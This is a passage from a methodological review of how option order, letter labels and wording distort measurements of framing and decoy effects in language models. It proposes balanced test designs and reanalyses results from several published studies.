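| Llama 3.1 | 58.1% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

The paper gives GPT-4's rate of choosing B as 74.27% in one place and 63.21% in another. The correct figure is 74.27%, because the rates for B in the separate conditions average about 74%, and 63.21% is the rate of choosing the first option, printed again by mistake. In the worst case, with letter labels, the "closer" question and B listed first, GPT-4 chose B 91.67% of the time.

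Replacing letters with symbols did not remove GPT-4's bias. With letters, GPT-4 picked the first option in 53.6% of replies, so nearly all of its bias concerned the letter. With symbols, its label preference almost disappeared, but its position preference rose to 73.4%. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model relies more on order when the labels provide less information. Someone who measured only label preference would have wrongly concluded that the symbols fixed the bias.

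The wording of the question mattered too. GPT-4 picked the first option in 70.4% of replies when asked which set was closer and in 56.4% when asked which was farther. The closer set cannot also be the farther one, so the two rates would add up to 100% if the choices reflected only similarity, but they add up to 127%. The preference for B also changed, from 79.7% under "closer" to 68.6% under "farther". So the strength of an artifact can depend on the wording, and when it does, a fixed layout does not protect a framing test.

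Telling the model about the design did not help. In a second experiment, with single words instead of sets and 64,800 prompts, Brucks and Toubia added the sentence "I have randomized the order and labels of these two items" to a third of the prompts. GPT-4 picked the first option in 63.8% of the prompts with that sentence, compared with 64.3% overall. With Llama 3.1, the sentence reversed the preference to favor the second item and made it stronger. Zheng and colleagues had already found that GPT-3.5's slot preference was slightly larger with a similar notice. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, reports that an instruction to avoid position bias raised the rate of choosing the second option by more than 5 points when the labels were (A) and (B).

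Pooling all 32 forms did work. The sets had been drawn at random, so Set 2 should beat the other set about half the time. After pooling, it won 50.01% of the time with GPT-4 and 50.06% with Llama 3.1, whereas its win rate on single forms had been as high as 100%.

The 50.01% figure confirms that the design is balanced, but it is weak evidence about the model's judgments. Brucks and Toubia describe it as the share of triplets in which Set 2 was the majority answer. But a share of 180 triplets changes in steps of more than half a percentage point, so it can't equal 50.01%. The figure looks more like the share of all 5,447 replies that chose Set 2, which would be close to 50% for almost any model. Preferences for a position or letter cancel out over the 32 forms. Sound judgments cancel out too, because a model that judges Set 2 closer picks it when asked which set is closer and picks the other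 set when asked which is farther.

Balanced answers are not necessarily accurate. As Brucks and Toubia point out, a coin flip is unbiased but useless. They therefore scored pooled answers about single words against Word2Vec, an older program that estimates how similar two words are in meaning. Pooling made the answers more accurate as well as more balanced. Word2Vec is a rough standard, but the framing and decoy tests have no standard for accuracy, since neither option in the disease problem, for example, is the correct answer.

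### Earlier findings on letters and order

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models from 2023 on exam-style questions, and their work is the usual source for the claim that models prefer particular letters rather than particular positions. They first showed that accuracy depended on which slot held the correct answer. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 53.1% with the answers in their original order. It scored 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A and 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

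Zheng and colleagues then tried to separate preference for a letter from preference for a position. They measured slot preference as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the letters, which is zero if the model does equally well wherever the answer is. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, breaks the link between letter and position, but this lowered the figure only to 5.1. Removing the letters lowered it to 1.0. They concluded that most of the preference was for letters, and that position preference existed but was irregular. In the larger Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the unevenness on two of the three benchmarks, which would happen if a letter preference had been offsetting an opposite position preference.

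Removing the letters also changed the answer format, because GPT-3.5 then had to write out the whole option it had chosen. The drop from 5.5 to 1.0 could come from either the missing labels or the new format.

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) is often cited for finding that reordering options moves accuracy by 13 to 75 percentage points. These figures compare the best and worst orders for each question, chosen with knowledge of the correct answer. GPT-4, for instance, scored 92.3% on a set of logic puzzles, but could have scored anywhere from 84.2% to 97.3% depending on the order. A model that made a new random guess for every order would range from almost 0% to almost 100% on this measure, even with no preference for a position or letter. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the effect of adversarial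 ordering, and it overstates the effect of shuffling the options. The paper also found that the gap grew with a model's error rate, which is more useful for choice tests. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka infer that order matters most when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options.

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) ran order, symbols and both together as separate conditions, and the method has been available to researchers ever since.

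### How current models stand

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement. It tested eight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, putting the correct answer to every MMLU question in each slot in turn. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst slots when it answers directly. In the last column, the prompt also contained five solved examples.

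| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less affected. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but among the others, the trend is loose when they answer directly: Qwen3-235B has a wider spread than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a wider one than its predecessor. Letting models reason first narrowed most of the gaps. Even with a prompt to think step by step, GPT-5.2's spread was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The labels always ran from A to D, so these are slot preferences, regardless of the term used in the paper's title.

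Exam questions with one clearly right answer, like the easy control items in the driving dilemmas, also tend to hide slot preferences. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no significant effect of shuffling on the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on 1,037 questions with the original order and 98.7% with a shuffled one.

Models can prefer certain answer slots even when they are not shown the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models only the four options from items in a Ukrainian examination for judges and placed the correct option in each slot in turn. In these runs, from August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last slot 45% of the time and the first 7.7%. It found the correct answer in 12% of items when that answer came first and in 65% when it came last. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 chose all four slots almost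 equally often. In further runs in November, with the options in their published order, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B in 59% of items and Mistral Large 3 chose D in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose each letter in 20% to 28%. Because strong models differ so widely, researchers cannot assume that a new one has no slot preference.

Choices without a correct answer give a similar picture.

- In *PerSo* (2026), which asked models to choose between two persuaders, 12 of 15 models picked the first one 45% to 58% of the time. The other three favored the second, at 60% to 65.5%.
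- *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) drew a new order for every run. Its GPT model chose the second of two options in 61.8% of runs on arms control, and in 49.9% on nuclear proliferation.
- *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, asked about each pair in both orders. One model leaned toward the second statement by 3.6 points in one study and showed almost no lean in another.
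- Shopping agents in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when there was little else to go on.

The shopping study also measured how large a price difference it took to offset the position preference. When two products were identical and cost the same, every model almost always chose the first. A price difference of 3.2% or less offset this preference in the price-sensitive models, but it took 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two small models. A model can therefore choose the first of two equal options almost every time even when its position preference is weak. The direction of the preference also varies between models and can change with the topic, so a correction estimated on one task should not be applied to another.

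Few recent studies can show whether these preferences are for positions or for letters, and the results of those that can mostly point to positions. Ovcharov replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters and with digits. Across the three label sets, Sonnet 4.6 chose the first position 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time, although its rate for the last position varied between 31% and 48%. The stable first-position rate rules out a dislike of the character "A", but not quite a dislike of whatever label begins a familiar series, as A and 1 both do. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) addressed that possibility by numbering long lists of options in reverse, and models still favored the early positions, which now had high numbers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found order effects of up to 23 points in gpt-5-mini, but found no effect of which letter stood for which answer.

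This is the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found in 2023. Both the models and the tasks have changed since then, and no study has run the same four forms on old and new models to show which change explains the difference. Until one does, findings that models prefer certain letters or certain positions apply only to the models tested.

### Neutral and identical labels

To avoid label effects, a researcher might remove the labels or, less drastically, replace them with neutral ones. Padolsey, an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, found that eight models chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time, and that labels without a natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced the preference by 4 to 7 points. That removes perhaps half of the excess over an even split, and GPT-4's reaction to symbols shows that position preference may grow as label preference shrinks.

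Giving every option the same label goes further, because the model then can't favor one label over another. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, put a dash in front of every option and asked the model to repeat its chosen option in full. A second, small model then matched the reply to the closest option.

Nowak and colleagues tested this on NonsenseQA, which consists of 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random answers, one arbitrarily marked correct. Nobody can do better than 25% by reading the questions. Each prompt also contained five solved examples. In the main runs, the correct answer was in the same slot in all the examples and in the test question, so a model could score by copying the pattern. With ordinary letters as labels, all 13 models did so to some extent. None averaged below 40%, and some exceeded 95%.

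They then changed the labels and the form of the reply separately, which is the step missing from the work of 2023.

| Labels | Reply | Result on NonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Letter | No model near 25% on average |
| Dashes | Letter | Lower, but several models still high |
| Letters | Full text | Six of 13 models near 25% on average |
| Dashes | Full text | Eight of 13 models at 25% on average |

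Changing the form of the reply made more difference than changing the labels, and changing both worked best. This suggests that part of the improvement Zheng and colleagues credited to removing the letters came from having the model write out its answer. Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b stayed well above 25% even with dashes as labels and answers written out in full.

These numbers come from models copying a pattern in solved examples. When the correct answers were scattered at random, every model scored about 25% even with letters. A framing test that gives no solved examples has no pattern to copy, so NonsenseQA does not show how much dashes would help there. The results on real exams are closer to that case, though most of those runs also moved the answers in the examples. Over five benchmarks, dashes and full text cut the variance in accuracy between answer positions to about a third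 on average. But on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the variance did not fall, and for Llama 3.1 it more than tripled on a multilingual exam. The extra computation, measured for one model on one benchmark, was about 3%.

Removing option labels makes scoring errors more likely. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, removed labels and randomized order, separately and together, for Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU. Either change alone left accuracy within 3 percentage points of the original 67.6%. Both together gave the most even spread of choices but reduced accuracy to 23.8%, about what guessing would achieve. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the model losing its shortcuts. It is more likely that the scoring no longer matched replies to the right options, since a model that can answer the questions under either change alone should still be able to answer them under both. Mismatched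 replies would also appear evenly spread across the options. Running a few items with obvious answers through the same scoring would reveal such a fault.

Giving the options identical labels does not remove the position preference, so each item still has to appear in both orders. The framing test then needs two forms instead of four, and 2,000 calls instead of 4,000. Two forms are enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether the wording changes the choice. Finding out why an earlier study with lettered options got a different result requires the letters and all four forms.

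## Testing for framing effects

A sound framing test changes the wording and keeps the outcomes, option order, labels and scoring the same. The researcher has to decide how to do this before sending the first prompt.

### Building the test

Each option must lead to the same result under both wordings, and every topic must appear in both. If a disease item always mentions lives saved and a wildfire item always mentions hectares lost, a difference between them could come from the topic. In the disease problem, "200 people are saved" matches "400 people die" as long as everyone who isn't saved dies. But the first wording leaves out the other 400, so a careful reader could take it to mean that at least 200 survive. A third version that gives both numbers ("200 people are saved and 400 die") shows which of the two shorter wordings moves the model away from its choice on the full description.

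Each wording then goes into all four forms from the last section, making eight versions of each item. Every version gets the same number of replies.

Averaging over the forms can still mislead when the wording changes the strength of a position preference, as it did for GPT-4 in Brucks and Toubia's experiment. Suppose that, position aside, a model's log-odds of choosing the gamble are −2 under both wordings. Its position preference for B is zero when the wording is about lives saved, but 4 in log-odds when it is about lives lost.

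| Wording | Gamble as B | Gamble as A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved, no pull | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Lives lost, pull of 4 | 88% | 0.2% | 44% |

The averages show an apparent framing effect of 32 points, although the appeal of the gamble never changed. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders instead gives the correct value, −2, under both wordings. A stronger pull moves an item's average toward 50% but never past it, which allows a rough check on published studies that report only averages. If a new wording moves choices from well below 50% to well above it, a change in pull is unlikely to be the explanation.

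The test also needs some items with a clear best answer, in both wordings.

| Better option | Lives saved | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sure program | 200 saved for certain, or a 1/3 chance that 200 are saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody is | 400 die for certain, or a 1/3 chance that 400 die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do |
| Gamble | 200 saved for certain, or a 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved and a 2/3 chance that 200 are | 400 die for certain, or a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that 400 do |

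A model that picks the sure program by default will fail the second row. A model that fails only the lives-lost column may have misread the task, for example by naming the program to avoid instead of the one to choose. Passing these items shows that the model interpreted the options correctly, but position preferences can still determine its answers to harder items.

Finally, the researcher decides how to count replies that choose neither program. One wording may draw more refusals than the other, so this decision can change the result. A reasonable plan is to leave these replies out of the main comparison, report how many there were for each wording, and calculate the smallest and largest gaps between the wordings that would be possible if every reply had chosen a program. The researcher can also ask again, as Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) did in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing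 in Six Large Language Models*. Whenever an answer named both options or neither, they asked once more for a single letter, and they ended up with a valid choice in all 11,519 runs they analyzed.

Uncertain answers can also be part of a framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which restating a probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of advice in about a third of high-stakes cases. Most of those changes were to or from an uncertain answer, so a researcher who discarded uncertain answers would have missed them.

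### Framing effects that hold up when the order varies

Jones and Steinhardt met the main conditions in 2022, since their prompts to GPT-3 covered all four forms under both wordings. When the chance of success was below one half, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11.3% of the time with the wording about lives saved and 60.0% with the wording about deaths. These figures are averages over five probabilities from 1/6 to 2/5, not results for the original one-third problem alone.

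| Chance of success | Prompts per wording | Lives saved | Lives lost | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 160 | 11.3% | 60.0% | 49 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 32 | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25 | 1.1 |
| Above 1/2 | 160 | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9 | 1.0 |

Jones and Steinhardt point out that GPT-3 mostly took the gamble under both wordings when the chance of success was high, and suggest that people might do the same. But the wording still mattered when the chance was above one half, and its effect in log-odds was about as large as at one half. The effect looks much smaller in percentage points because the rates of taking the gamble were already near their maximum.

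A constant preference for a letter or position cannot have produced these gaps, since every form appeared equally often under each wording. A preference that grew stronger under the lives-lost wording could explain the middle row, where both rates are below 50%, but it explains the top row poorly, since the rate there crossed 50%. Results for each form would have settled the question, but Jones and Steinhardt did not publish them. The 49-point gap is good evidence of a framing effect in GPT-3, but it comes from one old model and one famous problem that may have been in its training data.

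Chandramouli and Gernand's November 2026 study covers six newer models and four topics: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage to equipment and a wildfire. The safe option always kept one third of what was at risk, and the gamble kept everything or nothing. Two topics gave the gamble a one-in-three chance of success, and the other two gave only a range of 10% to 50%.

The original scenarios described the outbreak and the fund in terms of gains, and the storm and the wildfire in terms of losses. Mirrored versions swapped the wording, so every topic appeared both ways. Each model answered each version 30 times at a temperature of 1, with the safe option randomly placed as A or B. In some conditions, the model could first read two, three or four of seven information cards about matters such as cost and the worst case. The gaps below are the rate of safe choices under gain wording minus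 the rate under loss wording, in percentage points.

| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain / loss | Gap, no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
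| GPT-4o mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models gambled more under loss wording, as people usually do. The gap was at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored scenarios, so the choice of topics does not explain it.

Chance differences in option order also don't explain the gaps in the table. With 120 runs per wording, uneven placement would typically create a gap of about 6 points in either direction for a model that always answered A, far less than the smallest gap observed.

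A letter preference that changes with the wording is harder to rule out, because letter and position changed together and the paper doesn't report results by position. Four of the models dropped from more than 80% safe choices to less than 40%, and a change in letter preference could hardly produce that drop. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 50% under both wordings, so a preference for one letter under the loss wording remains possible for them.

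The same doubt applies to some results with cards. Under loss wording, Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option in 46 of 90 runs on the outbreak and 46 of 90 on the storm. A model would give that result if it were indifferent between the options or if it always answered with the same letter. Chandramouli and Gernand have published the models' outputs, so splitting the runs by position may distinguish these explanations without any new calls.

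### What reading more information changed

Every model had a smaller gap with two cards than with none, but this is weak evidence that information reduces framing effects. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, which would push a model toward the safe option whatever the wording. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, and the conditions with cards used a two-step prompt, while the condition without them used a single step.

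Saturation makes the drop look larger than it was. With cards, the models chose the safe option in 96% to 100% of runs under gain wording, so the gap could hardly grow on that side. Gemini's gap over all versions, including paraphrases, fell from 30 points without cards to 8 with four cards, but its framing effect stayed about the same when measured in log-odds. A regression put the effect of loss wording at −2.1 in both conditions, although the estimate with four cards is imprecise.

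The mirrored scenarios mattered most for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On the original four scenarios, these models had gaps of 0 to 2 points with cards, so a study without mirrored versions would have found almost no framing effect. On the mirrored versions, the gaps ranged from 7 to 29 points. Almost all of the gap on the mirrored versions came from the outbreak described as 400 certain deaths, where GPT-4.1 chose the safe program in 73% of runs with cards and GPT-4o in 66%. Both models chose the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every other scenario. Excluding the outbreak, their balanced gaps with cards were at most 3 points.

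The models may have learned a pattern from the well-known disease problem or reacted to the explicit mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation, and they note that the two outbreak versions may not read as exact complements. A test that uses only the disease problem is therefore a poor basis for general claims about framing.

Without cards, the gap also varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, across the original wording and two paraphrases that kept the same numbers and frame. The study's confidence intervals cover repeated runs of the same prompts, so they do not show how much results would vary with new scenarios.

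The study also included 198 students, but they are not a matched comparison group. They saw only the original scenarios, always with the two gain scenarios first, so wording, topic and order all changed together. Overall, they chose the safe option in 67% of gain decisions and 56% of loss decisions. The gap was 19 points when they opened at most one card, and there was no clear gap when they opened more. But students chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer in the loss scenarios at the end, so these results cannot show that reading cards made them less sensitive to wording.

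All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models were sensitive to the frame and reasoning models were not. A gap found in a model that answers immediately may not appear in one that reasons first.

### Framing scores in a 30-bias benchmark

Malberg and colleagues measured framing effects with ratings instead of a choice between two programs. The model answers each version of a test on a scale of seven or 11 points. In its most common form, the bias score is the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger rating. The 20 models had an average framing score of 0.41, compared with 0.01 for random answers.

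The benchmark reverses the order of the answer options in a random half of its tests. Each test includes both versions, so its two ratings should normally come from the same option order. A model that always picked the first option would then give the same rating twice and score 0. A consistent preference for one position would therefore lower the framing score, so the average of 0.41 is reasonable evidence that framing changed these models' ratings.

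The size of the score is harder to interpret. A move from 1 to 2 on the scale counts as 0.5, while a move from 6 to 7 counts as 0.14, so a model that gives low ratings gets a higher score for the same one-point shift. GPT-4o scored 0.48 and GPT-4o mini 0.43, a difference small enough that it could come from where on the scale each model's ratings fell. The scores also can't be compared with gaps in percentage points. A low score may also mean that a model answers poorly in general. Llama 3.2 1B scored only 0.10 on framing, but it failed to choose an option in 33% of all the benchmark's test cases.

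### A voting dilemma with fixed letters

Some large framing effects come from tests that used only one layout. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families on a voting dilemma. Anyone who votes A survives, while those who vote B survive only if enough others do too. In the prompt that emphasized the individual, choosing A means you survive, and choosing B means you die if less than half choose it. In the prompt that emphasized the group, the B voters die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B.

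Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The share of B replies was 4.3% with the individual prompt and 68.8% with the group prompt. Wang and Zhang conclude that framing alone can dominate a model's choices.

In both prompts, A was the safe vote and B the cooperative one, and A was mentioned first. The paper describes no version with the letters or the order swapped. A constant letter preference could not have caused the rise, but a preference that changed between the prompts could have. Even a small change could be enough, because Wang and Zhang used a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies log-odds by ten. If a model answers immediately with a letter and its log-odds of choosing B rise from −0.3 to 0.3, its rate of B replies rises from 43% to 57% at a temperature of 1, but from 5% to 95% at 0.1.

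The low temperature also makes a model's 20 replies to a prompt nearly identical, so the evidence is closer to 82 observations per prompt than to 1,640. The paper's significance tests count every reply separately and therefore overstate the strength of the evidence.

The two prompts also differ in more than emphasis. The individual prompt guarantees that A voters survive, which the model has to infer from the group prompt. Only the group prompt mentions that everyone could survive. It gives no outcome if exactly half vote for B, although Wang and Zhang's proof of equivalence assumes that everyone lives in that case. Someone who saw the prompts side by side might reasonably treat them as different problems, in which case the norm of invariance would not apply.

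How refusals are counted changes the size of the gap but not its direction. Wang and Zhang classed 98 replies to the individual prompt and 166 to the group prompt as non-compliant, and kept them in the denominator. Removing them raises the overall gap from 64.5 to 72.0 points. Counting each of them as whichever answer narrows the gap lowers it to 58.5 points.

| Models | B replies as a share of all replies | B replies as a share of valid replies |
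|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 4.3% → 68.8% | 4.5% → 76.5% |
| Claude | 0% → 71.4% | 0% → 100% |
| Kimi | 0% → 80.0% | 0% → 98.0% |
| GPT | 8.9% → 71.1% | 9.0% → 77.8% |
| GLM | 4.4% → 46.3% | 4.4% → 58.7% |
| Gemini | 0% → 37.5% | 0% → 42.9% |

The rule for handling refusals has a bigger effect on comparisons between families. Claude has the fifth-largest gap of the 11 families when refusals are included, and ties with Mistral for the largest when they are excluded.

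The share of B answers changed much less in replies with visible reasoning (from 0.3% to 25.4%) than in the rest (from 5.4% to 81.1%). This comparison does not hold the model constant, so reasoning may not be the cause.

Wang and Zhang found that replacing one of these prompts with the other changed the letter that most models gave. Splitting the 20 replies across the four forms would have shown whether the models' votes changed too.

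### A framing score without two frames

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper et al., 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and analyzed more than 2.8 million replies. In its example of a framing item, the model chooses between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, because the first has a success rate of 89%. Each model's resistance score is the share of its replies that are not biased. On framing, the scores ranged from 0.13 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.94 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

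This score can support only a level claim because it doesn't compare two wordings of the same choice. On the example item, a model that always picked the second surgeon would look completely biased, and one that always picked the first would look completely resistant. The paper's description of its method doesn't mention shuffling or balancing the options. If the biased answer came first as often as second, a score of 0.13 would point to a real attraction to success rates, because a model that chose only by position would score about 0.5. Without balancing, the score could reflect either an attraction to success rates or a preference for one position.

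A reply unrelated to either option also raises the score, because it counts as resistance. The right choice depends on subtracting 11 from 100, which may be why reasoning ability accounted for 21.5% of the variation in framing scores but less than 4% for each of the other seven biases. Knipper and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that intermediate reasoning steps protect against framing in particular.

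Items like this one are good for checking that a model understands the options. To test for framing, a researcher would also swap the frames for the same two surgeons, giving the first an 89% success rate and the second a 17% mortality rate, and would run both versions in both orders. A model that keeps choosing the surgeon described by a success rate shows a framing effect, and a model that keeps choosing the surgeon listed second shows a position preference.

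## Testing for decoy effects

Adding a decoy, unlike changing the wording, always changes the layout of the list. If the decoy goes at the end, the option that was last moves to the middle, and a model that favors the last slot will choose that option less often just because of its new position.

### A decoy effect made of position

Suppose a model has no preference between the target and the competitor and never picks the decoy, because the decoy is plainly worse. Suppose it also gives the last slot three times the weight of any other.

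| Menu without decoy | Target chosen | Menu with decoy | Target chosen | Apparent decoy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, competitor | 25% | Target, competitor, decoy | 50% | +25 points |
| Competitor, target | 75% | Competitor, target, decoy | 50% | −25 points |
| Average | 50% | Average | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, the competitor starts in the favored slot and is chosen three times out of four. The decoy then takes that slot but is too poor to be chosen despite the extra weight, so the other two options split the choices evenly. A researcher who used only this order would report a 25-point decoy effect, slightly larger than the 22 points Huber and colleagues found for one of their cars. The opposite order gives an equally large effect in the wrong direction.

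Preferences of this kind are common in shopping agents. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models on pairs of products. When the researchers matched the products, 13 of the models were sensitive to order and usually favored the product they viewed second. The second product is last in a list of two, but a decoy added at the end would take that position.

Averaging the two orders removes the false decoy effect only if the model favors neither the target nor the competitor apart from their order. Suppose the target's content makes it three times as attractive as the competitor. Without the decoy, the model picks the target 50% of the time when it comes first and 90% when it comes last, an average of 70%. With the decoy at the end, it picks the target 75% of the time in either order, which leaves a false effect of 5 percentage points. Using all six orders of the three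 options cuts this to 1.7 points. Calculating the log-odds of target against competitor for each order and averaging those, instead of the percentages, removes it.

### What a balanced test contains

The best protection is a second decoy that is clearly worse than the competitor but not clearly worse than the target. The main comparison is then between two menus of three options, each with one of the decoys. The options fill the same slots in both menus, and only the content of the decoy differs.

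Let *a* be the log-odds of choosing the target over the competitor on content alone, *s* the pull of their slots in a given order, and *d* the decoy effect. In that order, the log-odds are

- *a* + *s* + *d* with the decoy aimed at the target
- *a* + *s* − *d* with the decoy aimed at the competitor

Half the difference is *d*, whatever the order. Any other effect of a third option on the odds also cancels, provided it is the same in both menus. In the worked example above, the model picks the target 50% of the time with either decoy at the end of the list, so even a single order would correctly show no decoy effect.

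A full test has four menus.

| Menu | Orders | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target and competitor | 2 | Shows whether the target's own share rises when a decoy is added |
| Both, plus a decoy aimed at the target | 6 | Main comparison |
| Both, plus a decoy aimed at the competitor | 6 | Main comparison |
| Both, plus an option worse than both | 6 | Shows what any third option does |

That makes 20 lists per item, or 10,000 calls for 50 items with ten replies to each list. A researcher on a small budget can drop the first menu if they only want to know whether decoys shift the balance between the two main options. Claims about regularity still require the first menu, because they concern the target's own share.

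Rotation, which would use three orders instead of six, is a poor economy here. Starting from target, competitor, decoy, it gives

- target, competitor, decoy
- competitor, decoy, target
- decoy, target, competitor

Rotating the order target, competitor, decoy puts each option in each slot once, but the target comes before the competitor in two of the three lists. A model that always takes the first acceptable option it reads would pick the target 67% of the time, compared with 50% in a balanced menu of two, and so appear to have a 17-point decoy effect. Rotation also keeps neighbors together, so the decoy comes right after the competitor twice and never right after the target. The other three orders have the opposite imbalances, so running all six removes both. Jeong and colleagues tested this kind of placement as a separate factor, using exam questions with the most similar wrong answer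 next to the right one and away from it.

Labels can affect the choice because a menu of three has a letter that the menu of two lacks. Marking every option with the same dash avoids this problem, as does drawing new letters at random for each call. The order of the attributes matters too. If every product lists price before quality and the target is always the cheaper one, a model that gives more weight to the first attribute will favor the target. Listing quality first in half the items balances this.

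Researchers should also report how often the model chose the decoy. A model that reads the options should almost never choose it, while one that answers by position alone will choose it a third of the time across the six orders. New products are safer than textbook ones, which is why *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tested models that simulate individual consumers, used newly developed items.

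This design is needed even when the prompt tells the model to ignore an option's position. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), giving shopping agents that instruction about products reduced position effects but did not remove them.

### The first product tests

Itzhak and colleagues ran the best-known decoy test on language models. They described frying pans, phones, cars and real estate by a realistic price and a quality rating, using four prompt templates. Each decoy was worse than its target by 25% or 50% in price, by 10 to 20 points in quality, or by both. The target was the more expensive product in some menus and the cheaper one in others.

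The scores below are changes in the target's share when a decoy joins the menu, and the last column averages the two.

| Model | Expensive target | Cheaper target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (base GPT-3) | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
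| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 (one example in prompt) | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that training a model to follow instructions or satisfy human raters introduces or amplifies biases. The decoy-effect results in the table give this conclusion mixed support.

DaVinci chose the last option almost every time. A model that always does this picks the target in half of the two-option menus and a third of the three-option menus, averaged over every order of the options. Its score is 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17, which is almost exactly DaVinci's. DaVinci's negative scores therefore don't show a reversed decoy effect. The rise from DaVinci to DaVinci-003 is mostly the loss of this position bias, since a model that stopped choosing by position and ignored decoys would also move from −0.17 to 0. Itzhak and colleagues also scored the two models differently. They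 compared the likelihoods of preset answers for the base models but read the written replies of the tuned ones.

Flan-T5 shows a ceiling effect because it chose the more expensive product in nearly 100% of the menus without a decoy. Adding a decoy could do little except lower that product's share and raise the cheaper one's. The scores of −0.18 and 0.20 match this pattern and average nearly zero.

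The average is informative because the two products' shares add up to 100% in the menu of two, so a fixed preference for expensive products cancels out. As long as both scores use the same menus of two, the average can be positive only if products do better with their own decoy than with their rival's. GPT-4 and Mistral-Instruct pass this test. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because sometimes answering by slot pulls a model's score toward −0.17, which could hide a small decoy effect. Leaving out choices of the decoy and calculating the target's share of the remaining choices would avoid this problem.

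*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a simulation of sellers and shopping agents, treats these results as more uniform than they are. It cites Itzhak and colleagues and adds a fixed 0.4 to the utility of any target with a decoy. In a standard logit choice rule, that would raise a 50% share to 60%. The only published score near 0.4 is GPT-4's 0.38 for expensive targets, but that score measures a change in share, not utility. GPT-4's score for cheaper targets was 0.05.

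### Choosing between job candidates

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs, from nurse to welder. A typical target candidate had three years of experience in one skill and six in another, the competitor had six and three, and the decoy had two and five. They told the models that the two skills were equally important.

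The researchers tested all six orders of the three candidates. For GPT-3.5 they read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, and for GPT-4 they sampled 100 replies per order. After averaging over the orders, they found that the decoy raised the target's share for every job in both models, except mechanical engineer in GPT-4.

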